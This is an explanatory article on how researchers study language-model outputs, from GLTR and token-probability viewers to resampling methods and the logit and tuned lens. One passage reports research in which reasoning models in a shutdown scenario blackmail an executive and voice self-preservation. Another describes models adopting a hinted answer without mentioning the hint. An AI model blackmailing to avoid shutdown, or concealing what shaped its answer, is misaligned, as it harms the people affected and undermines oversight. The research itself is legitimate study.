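# How researchers study the way language models build their outputs: from token-probability viewers to intervention workbenches

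## How a language model chooses its next token

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computation inside it. Most of its work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but the procedure itself sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can print every weight and every intermediate result the model computes from a given input, but the printout explains very little. Researchers try to work out which intermediate results affect a given output, and how.

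The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published on the site Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish this kind of analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which were then losing credibility. The early work was on image models. In December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended it to language models and defined the aim as reverse engineering a model's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Specialists in language processing had been doing similar work under other names since about 2016, and several of them complained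 that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. The label is still used loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found people applying it to research that makes causal claims about a model's internal states, to any inspection of a model's insides, to the work of one particular community, and to interpretability research as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the strict sense, requiring that the work engage with a model's internals and use interventions to support claims of cause and effect.

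### From text to vectors

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show people without a technical background what happens inside a model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the main model used in the paper, continues the prompt with "Rome".

Before the model runs, a separate program splits the text into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In this model, "Colosseum" takes four tokens, the last of which is "um", but the word may be split differently for another model. If the other six words take one token each, the prompt is ten tokens long.

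Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. (Some models also add a vector for the token's position.) The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage the vector for "um" contains no information about the Colosseum, because "um" gets the same vector at the end of any word the tokenizer splits there.

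A stack of layers then updates the ten vectors. GPT-3 has 96 layers and Llama-3.1-405B has 126. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at one place for one input.

### The residual stream

Neither part of a layer replaces the vector that comes into it. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage and colleagues gave the running vector at each position the name residual stream, and what it contains after any layer is the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, for layer $\ell$:

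$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_{k-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream after that layer adds its attention output.

Much later work relies on this sum. Whatever one component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding roughly the negative of what was there. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons (internal units) as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream carries the combined output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. This crowding is one reason a raw residual-stream vector is so hard to interpret by looking at it.

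Attention heads move information between positions. At every position a head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

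($d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is a function explained below.) The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the values and output matrix determine what gets copied. Elhage and colleagues showed that researchers can study these two halves of a head separately.

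The restriction $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so nothing computed at "um" can depend on the later word "city".

An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responded. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), following earlier work, describes this as a memory lookup in which the pattern is the key and the output vector is the stored value. Barez and colleagues say that attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

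For the Colosseum prompt, this suggests that heads at "um" combine the four pieces of the name, MLPs there add what the model has learned about the building, including its city, and heads at "of" bring the city to that last position, where the model predicts the next word. This explanation is plausible, but nothing so far shows that it is true of any particular model. The part about MLPs is the most doubtful. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their 2021 analysis because they had made so little progress in understanding them.

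A language model must still move some information between positions. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no layers and passes the embedding straight to the output. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". At the end of the Colosseum prompt, it could use only "of" to predict the next token.

### From the last vector to a chosen token

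After the final layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix. The result is one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because this step is linear, it can run on each term of the sum separately. Ferrando and colleagues use that fact to write the logits as a total of contributions:

$$\text{logits} = W_U h_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\,(\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} W_U\,(\text{MLP output})$$

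So one can calculate how much a given head adds directly to the logit of "Rome", with two limitations. First, transformers rescale the vector before the unembedding, a step called layer normalization, and the formula holds only if one fixes the scale at its value in that run. Second, and more seriously, the calculation leaves out the head's indirect effects. Its output also feeds into every later component, so a head could add nothing directly to the logit of "Rome" and still be indispensable because a later MLP depends on its output. The sum accounts for the final score but doesn't show what would happen if a term were missing.

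The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With logits $z_i$ and a setting $T$, the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This example uses a related prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and assumes that the vocabulary has only three tokens. The logits in this table are invented.

| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.5$ |
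|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 20.09 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Rome | 2 | 7.39 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| London | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

At temperature 1 the three exponentials add up to 28.47, so Paris gets 20.09 / 28.47, or about 0.71. (The rounded column adds up to 1.01.) Halving the temperature doubles every logit before the exponential, to 6, 4 and 0, which pushes the probabilities further apart but never changes their order. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, because at a given temperature the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Paris is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as Rome at temperature 1 and $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely at 0.5. Many experiments therefore report the logit difference, which is one answer's logit minus a rival's.

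Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 this imaginary model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome about one time in four. Lowering the temperature towards zero makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

Temperature and the random draw come after the network has computed the logits. A wrong answer in a chat window may therefore arise because the network ranked the right token first but the draw picked another, or because the network gave the wrong token the highest logit. Only the second case involves a mistaken ranking inside the model to explain, and a single reply is not enough to tell which case occurred.

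### A prediction at every position, and a new run for every token

The unembedding produces a prediction at each of the ten positions in the Colosseum prompt. One distribution covers what might follow "The", another covers what might follow "The Colosseum", and so on up to "of". When a model generates text, the software discards all but the last distribution, so users of a chat assistant never see the others. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who were so puzzled that the model predicts at every position, and not only at the end, that an unplanned discussion of it took up much of the session.

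This also matters for reading a model's internals, because the stream at "um" has to support a guess about the next token, "is", and hold any information from the name that later positions will use.

Once the software has picked "Rome", it appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text to get the token after that. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. (In practice, software saves work by storing the keys and values of earlier positions, which the causal mask guarantees would come out the same.) Ferrando and colleagues give the probability of a whole text as a product, with one factor for each step:

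$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each run of the model uses only the weights and the text so far. If sampling had picked "Paris" as the location of the Colosseum, every later run would have started from a text that puts the Colosseum in Paris.

### Observation, intervention and verification

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into observation and intervention. Observation means reading outputs or activations without changing them. Intervention means changing the text, an activation or a weight, and measuring the effect on the output. According to Lincroft and colleagues, observation shows what a model represents, and intervention shows what it uses. Researchers can then verify an explanation by testing it on predictions that played no part in forming it.

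Work on the Colosseum prompt might begin with a reading. Lincroft and colleagues applied the unembedding to a state partway up the stack to list the tokens closest to it. At "um" in layer 40 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, "Rome" was among the top ten, although no city had appeared in the prompt yet. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the state at "Tower" in layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. These readings suggest the hypothesis that somewhere in the middle layers, the last token of a landmark's name carries the landmark's location, and that the final answer depends on it.

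The readings cannot show whether "Rome" at "um" affects anything later, so Lincroft and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the Colosseum prompt again and, at layer 20, replaced the state at "um" with the one from "Tower". In that prompt, replacing this one state was enough to change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

As Lincroft and colleagues point out, one such swap does not show that the information is only in that location, or that the same location matters for another pair of prompts. It also does not show whether the inserted state represented just the city or the Eiffel Tower more broadly, with the city as one fact among many.

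To verify the hypothesis, the researcher would address these doubts with new prompts and write down the expected answers before running them. If the hypothesis is right, patching in a state from the end of "The Brandenburg Gate" should change the model's answer about the Colosseum to "Berlin", and a state from another landmark in Rome should leave the answer unchanged. To test whether the state carries only the city or also other facts about the building, the researcher could make the same swap in "The Colosseum is mostly made of". If the patched model answers "iron", the state carried more than a location. If the swap worked for famous monuments in capital cities but failed for a church in a small town, the researcher would have to narrow the explanation to the cases it covers.

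## Token probabilities and alternative continuations

The most accessible evidence about how a model builds a text is the probability it gives each token. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) introduced an early public tool for viewing these probabilities, the Giant Language model Test Room (GLTR). They built it to help people recognize machine-written text, which was becoming hard to tell from human writing.

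### Detecting generated text with GLTR

GLTR takes a finished text, runs a language model over it and compares each word with the model's prediction for that position. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine-written text to contain few surprises. Most methods of generating text pick tokens near the top of the model's ranking, while people quite often choose a word that the model ranks low. For each word $x_i$, given the words before it, GLTR computes a probability, a rank and an entropy:

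$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \text{rank of } x_i \text{ in } p(\cdot \mid x_{<i}), \qquad H_i = -\sum_w p(w \mid x_{<i}) \log p(w \mid x_{<i})$$

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, regardless of which one comes next. In the invented Eiffel Tower example, the probabilities are 0.71 for "Paris", 0.26 for "Rome" and 0.04 for "London". If the text continued with "Rome", that word would have probability 0.26 and rank 2, but the entropy at that position would still be about 1.03 bits. Three equally likely tokens would give an entropy of 1.58 bits.

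The display colors each word by its rank among the model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. In one demonstration, a passage generated by the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had no purple words and very few red ones. A newspaper article and a scientific abstract had many more red and purple words.

To check the idea on more text, Gehrmann and colleagues collected 50 articles from each of six sources. Three sources were automatic (GPT-2 with two sampling settings, and a Washington Post system that writes up local sports and elections) and three were human (children's books, the New York Times and scientific abstracts). The researchers trained simple classifiers on four of the sources and tested them on the other two. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it rates a random machine text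 as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the share of words in each color band, with ranks from a small GPT-2, reached 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one that used word counts. Ranks from BERT, a different model, gave 0.85, which suggests that the detector didn't need access to the model that wrote the text.

The colors also seemed to help people. Thirty-five students in a language-processing course judged five texts without the colors and then five with them, and their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every student did the uncolored round first, or from the short tutorial the researchers gave between the rounds.

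Gehrmann and colleagues identified two ways detection could fail. Someone could set the generator to sample lower-ranked tokens more often, which would make the text somewhat less coherent, or have it write from a prompt the detector can't see, which changes the probabilities. The second problem applies to any chat reply pasted elsewhere without the conversation that produced it. Detection has remained difficult. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier for AI-written text in July 2023, about six months after releasing it, because of its low accuracy. That classifier worked differently from GLTR, but GLTR's results on GPT-2 are no reason to expect that it would detect text from a current model.

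### Colored text and token trees

The display has lasted better than the detector because the same colors are useful for studying the model. *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2* (Willison, 2023) describes a viewer that Linus Lee, who posts as thesephist (2023), built in January 2023. It colors each word by its surprise, or how improbable it is under the model. Surprise is usually measured as the negative log-probability, $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Rome" has a surprise of about 1.9 bits and "Paris" about 0.5.

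Lee noticed that GPT-2 predicts source code much more easily than ordinary prose, especially the indentation and punctuation. He also wrote that the display makes it easy to spot induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text. But the colors show only that repeated text becomes easier to predict. Attributing this to particular heads requires looking inside the model.

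In *Llama-Annotate*, Schultheis and John show the model's confidence in each token of any text, along with the alternatives, and suggest using the display as a spellchecker that takes account of context. Columbia University's *TokenProbe* does something similar for text as the model generates it. *LogitScope* reports the entropy and varentropy (the variance of the surprise across possible next tokens) at each step, and presents steps with high uncertainty as decision points. However, high uncertainty may reflect only a choice between near-synonyms such as "so" and "therefore".

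Some tools let users explore alternative continuations. In a teaching tool from the University of Southern California (2026), users can click a generated word to see a ranked list of words the model could have written there, then choose a different one to start a new branch. *LLM Token Tree* runs a prompt up to 100 times on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and combines the results into one tree, with counts on the branches.

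Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Unwritten*, drew the tree that beam search produces. This decoding method keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step and drops the rest, so the tree contains complete phrases that the user would not normally see. For a prompt about countries the world economy depends on, they counted the country names in each branch. Across their prompts and two models, the second-ranked branch usually contained more of the relevant words than the branch that became the output, so someone who reads only the output can miss much of what the model was likely to write.

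The trees also show a problem with reading probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model gives "bathtub", "tub" and "bath" 0.2 each and "cup" 0.25. "Cup" is the most probable answer, although the model puts 60% of its probability on some kind of bath. This is surface form competition, and the remedy in principle is to add up every wording of the same answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{wordings}} P(s)$$

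In practice, nobody can list all the wordings of an answer. Spinner and colleagues tested two examples from the 2021 paper that introduced the term "surface form competition". The first asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water. As expected, GPT-2 ranked "Coffee cup" above the correct answer, "Whirlpool bath", and another small model ranked "Cup" above it. The second asked for the most populous nation in North America. Both models correctly ranked "U.S. of A." above "Canada", so the effect did not appear. Even the first result is weak evidence, because a model can also rank a cup higher for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

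### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open model can get the full probability distribution over next tokens at every step, but commercial interfaces return less. Microsoft's *LogProbs*, a documentation page for a scripting tool, describes the two usual options: the log-probability of each token and a list of the top alternatives with their log-probabilities. According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, a September 2026 paper from Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, OpenAI-style interfaces limit the number of alternatives returned per position, by default to 20.

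Twenty alternatives are enough for a token tree but not for calculating exact entropy, because the remaining tens of thousands of tokens may hold anything from almost none of the probability to a large part of it. Comparing two positions is also harder, because a token may appear on one list but not the other. The Salesforce team gives a missing token half the probability of the least likely token on the list, then rescales the probabilities. Log-probabilities may also differ between repeated requests. *LLM Token Tree* includes a warning that they sometimes seem to change even with a fixed random seed.

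### Changing the prompt

A viewer can show that a model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.26, but not which part of the prompt was responsible. Researchers can test this without access to activations by changing the prompt and running the model again. In a University of Virginia viewer for GPT-2, the user clicks on a token in the prompt, and the software reruns the model with that token masked out and marks which predictions the token had made more or less likely.

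Small edits to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. Spinner and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for the current GDP of India and ended the prompt with "A:" followed by zero, one or two spaces. The model gave a reasonable answer with no space but produced endless line breaks with one. They suspect the tokenizer is the cause, because it merges a space and a dollar sign into one token. In training, the model would have seen the space and dollar sign together, so a prompt that already ends in a space breaks the pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the space affected the output.

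They also asked the model which red berries grow on small green bushes. "Raspberries" was not among its top three answers. When they added an instruction not to use the word "raspberries", it became the most likely answer, and they concluded that the model had failed to grasp the negation. The comparison changes two things at once, though, since the new prompt contains both a prohibition and the word itself. A third prompt that mentioned raspberries without forbidding them would have shown whether the "not" had any effect. (The model was small and dates from 2023, so the result is also no guide to how current models handle negation.)

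### Forcing a different token

Researchers can also edit the model's own output. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked whether some tokens in a response are forks, where replacing one likely token with another changes the final answer. They studied GPT-3.5 using only its text and log-probabilities.

They started from one response, the base path $x^*$. At each position $t$ they took up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. For every candidate $w$ they kept the base path up to $t$, put $w$ in place and had the model write 30 continuations. A second language model, Gemini Flash, then extracted the final answer from each. If $R$ is a vector with a 1 for the answer given and 0 for all others, the average over continuations $s$ is the distribution of answers that follows from choosing $w$:

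$$o_{t,w} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[R\left(x^*_{<t},\, w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t}\right)\right], \qquad o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x^*_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

The second quantity, $o_t$, averages over the candidates, weighted by the model's probability of picking each. Plotting it along the response shows how the expected answer changes as the text grows. Because the method compares extracted answers, differences in wording matter much less than when researchers read single tokens.

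One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct, though this answer was far from certain. At token 34 the response named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and nearly all continuations from there ended with her as the answer. In a physics question, after writing a formula that works out to 8.9, the model assigned a probability of 54% to the digit 9 and only 29% to 8, and the response gave 9.8. Some forks were less obvious, such as one in a math problem where the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

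To count such cases, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far $o_t$ had moved from its starting point and fitted a statistical model to detect abrupt breaks in the resulting curve. They counted a response only if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break.

They also estimated how likely a response was to avoid every fork. At each position they added up the probabilities of all candidates that would shift the answer distribution by more than a threshold $\epsilon$. Call this hazard $h(t)$. The chance of getting through the first $t$ positions without such a shift is then

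$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t}\left(1 - h(t')\right)$$

(The paper prints $1 - \prod h(t')$, which would rise along the response. This looks like a misprint, since only the standard formula fits the reported values.)

| Task | Kind of problem | Responses with an abrupt break | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Simple symbolic reasoning | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
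| AQuA | Multiple-choice math | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Math word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Writing a short story | 7% | 0.27 |

The two measures can disagree. In CoinFlip, no response had an abrupt break, yet the average survival was only 0.20. This can happen because survival also counts unlikely tokens that the model didn't pick, and small risks compound over many tokens. With a 2% hazard at each of 80 tokens, the chance of getting through all 80 is $0.98^{80}$, or about 0.2.

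Analyzing each response took about a million tokens and cost roughly two dollars, so the study covers only 30 questions per task and one model, now several generations old. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may settle the outcome as they sample each token, instead of planning a response in advance. Their data fit that idea, but final answers alone can't rule out that the model had prepared both answers internally and needed the sampled token only to select one.

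### Resampling whole sentences

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore worked with sentences instead of tokens. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and chose ten difficult math problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

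The older way to measure the importance of a sentence was to interrupt the model and make it answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times before and after each sentence and compared the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are the same:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Calculations matter most by this measure, but an earlier sentence may have made a calculation almost inevitable. The measure assigns no importance to that earlier sentence if the model cannot yet answer at that point.

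So they let the model finish. They compared 100 complete continuations that kept sentence $S_i$ with 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. If $T_i$ said the same thing as $S_i$, the comparison would reveal nothing, so they kept only replacements with a different meaning. Counterfactual importance is the divergence between the resulting answers $A'_{S_i}$ and $A_{S_i}$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

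Here planning sentences and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to go back and check, came out ahead of calculations and recalled facts.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three bits (110). Expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this improvement, because the model has only begun the conversion.

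The definition of "different meaning" is a weak point. A separate model scores how similar two sentences are, and they count as different if their score is below the median for all sentence pairs. Another cutoff could change which sentences look important.

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures that need access to the model's internals. For the first, they found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, again mostly plans, doubts and checks. For the second, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the predictions in later sentences changed. Both measures correlated with resampling more than chance would explain, but the averages were only 0.22 and 0.20. The researchers consider this substantial because the measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, correlations this low mean the methods often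 identify different sentences as important. The attention scores also depend partly on where a sentence stands in the chain.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention score to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the influential ones. This extends the finding to a second model, but the support is limited because the method and sentence categories are the same.

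### When the model repeats what was removed

If a researcher replaces the sentence that introduces a plan, the model may still produce the same plan a few sentences later, making the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again each time the idea returned. The idea's resilience is the number of attempts it takes to keep it out. They then measured the original sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

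Macar and colleagues applied this to a test in which a model plays an email assistant that is about to be shut down and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. Models sometimes resort to blackmail, and their chains of thought may contain sentences about self-preservation. The researchers took 20 blackmailing responses from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times at each sentence. The self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. All the categories had looked about equally important under the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*.

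This is good evidence that the stated concern for survival did little to produce the blackmail in these responses. As Macar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out an influence that the model never stated. The stricter measure also has a statistical problem. If an idea usually returns, the continuations in which it never does are unusual, and they may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the answer.

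The same study casts doubt on a common kind of experiment, in which researchers insert a sentence into the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten or came from other chains of thought. For the rest, they sampled from the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets the rate of blackmail fell to zero. The handwritten ones barely changed that rate, although nearly two-thirds of them shifted the plan in the text just after the insertion. A null result with a handwritten sentence may therefore mean only that the model later returned to its original plan.

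Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning from one prompt to another, a text version of activation patching. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer, and picked 40 cases in which the model adopted that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, kept the first $i$ sentences of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the reasoning rarely went wrong at a single sentence.

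Intensive resampling works on one chain of thought at a time. For a study of how a model screens résumés, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 chains for each résumé and candidate name, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. They measured each group's effect as the average change in the probability of an interview after the model writes such a sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among those that lowered this probability most. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision.

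### Cheaper measures for reasoning models

Macar and colleagues regard the amount of computation required as the main limitation of resampling, and several papers from 2026 explore measures that need less. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each step contributes to the log-probability of later steps. The number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, the resulting scores predicted the effect of perturbing steps better than other methods did. However, the method works with one fixed text, so it doesn't show what else the model might have written.

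*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) returns to forced answers, for a different purpose. It measures whether the chain of thought matters at all. The chain is cut after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability that the model then gives its eventual answer $y$. The score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between that probability and the one after the full chain:

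$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\left(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k) \parallel \text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\right)$$

If the model gives its answer the same probability wherever the reasoning is cut off, the score is zero, and the written reasoning made no difference to the answer. A high score shows that the text as a whole mattered but doesn't identify the step responsible.

Reading off the model's uncertainty takes less computation than any other way of looking for forks. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses confidence estimates to choose where to branch in solutions to competition math problems. The tokens it picks tend to be short mathematical symbols, and on one set of problems, 83% of the branching points fell within or right after a key step. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much of a typical solution consists of key steps.

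*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports a more direct test. The Salesforce team wanted to branch at useful points during training, so they needed to know where the chance of a correct answer changes. They estimated that chance by resampling 16 times at each of up to 128 line breaks per solution, using four models and two sets of difficult questions. They then used several measures that needed little compute to pick ten line breaks each, and checked how well those ten points could reconstruct the full curve of estimated chances. Choosing by entropy did about as well as choosing blindly. In one example, six of the ten line breaks chosen by entropy were in a stretch where all the sampled continuations already reached the correct answer.

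This is fairly strong evidence against treating high entropy as a sign of a decision point, at least in long reasoning. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* instead proposes tracking changes in the model's current answer, either by making the model answer at each line break or by reading the answer from activations. Some measure of this kind came first in all eight combinations of model and question set. But the team tried several versions, and the margins were sometimes small. On one question set, GPT-5.5 matched the forced-answer measure and one of the two activation measures just by reading the solution and rating the steps.

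The result is compatible with *Thought Anchors*, even though forced answers missed the most important sentence in that paper's binary-digits problem. A forced answer shows what the model would answer now, and it often changes at about the same place as the eventual answer. It fails when a sentence starts a calculation that affects the answer only later. Forced answers are a reasonable way to choose where to resample, but a poor replacement for resampling when identifying which sentence made the difference.

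### What the location of a fork leaves open

Even unlimited resampling would show only where the outcome changed, not why. In the actress question, it showed that choosing "Mia" at token 34 led to the wrong answer. The model might have stored a false birth year for Mia Sara, matched "June 19" correctly but ignored the year, or favored her name because it is common in texts about actresses. Each explanation would produce the same probabilities at token 34 and the same collapse afterwards. More prompts, such as one asking for her birth year, could help separate these explanations, but a model can recall a fact when answering one question and not use it when answering another. Researchers have to examine the activations from which the model computed the probability of "Mia" to find out what it used in this response.

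## Reading a prediction at intermediate layers

The simplest way to read an activation is to treat it as if it were the model's last activation. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this method and named it the logit lens. It applies the unembedding, normally the model's last step, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The reading of "Rome" at the last token of "Colosseum", described earlier, used the logit lens.

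### The logit lens

A researcher runs the model on a text and saves the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, at whichever position is of interest. The next steps are to apply the model's final normalization, multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and sort the tokens by their logits. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make clear what this leaves out. If $F_k$ is the update that layer $k$ adds to the stream, then

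$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big), \qquad \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The lens drops the sum, so it gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Two positions show how the top token changed on the way up:

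| End of the text so far | Top token in earlier layers | Top token after the last layer | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-3, an aut" | oreceptor | oregressive | oregressive |
| "model with 175" | million | a comma | billion |

The early guesses are wrong but sensible, since "autoreceptor" is a real word and "million" often follows a number. The first layers generally gave either nonsense or a token of roughly the right type, and later layers gave better guesses. By the middle of the network, the final prediction was usually already near the top of the ranking.

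One could build a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the stream differently at every layer. It would give the same answers, but its intermediate readings would be noise. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why the lens works on GPT-2. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information tends to stay in the same format. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, so the lens may not work on another model.

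Even in GPT-2 there were exceptions. One test sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the token ranked poorly until the very last layers. The word was already in the text, so a poor rank at an intermediate layer does not mean the model lacks access to the information.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens hardly works on some other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on their example text, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The readings from GPT-2 had almost never looked like the input, so the lens can pick up different kinds of information in different models.

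The logit lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large amount of text and did the same for the model's final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. On the same measure, the final predictions of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differ from those of one with 12 billion by 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore climb the ranking from one layer to the next because the bias shrinks with depth, rather than because of anything the model computed from the prompt.

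They trace these failures to two causes. Later layers may add a similar vector on every input, and the logit lens replaces that vector with zero. Layers also differ in how they represent information, and a few dimensions with very large values appear at some depths but not others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which together make up an affine map:

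$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

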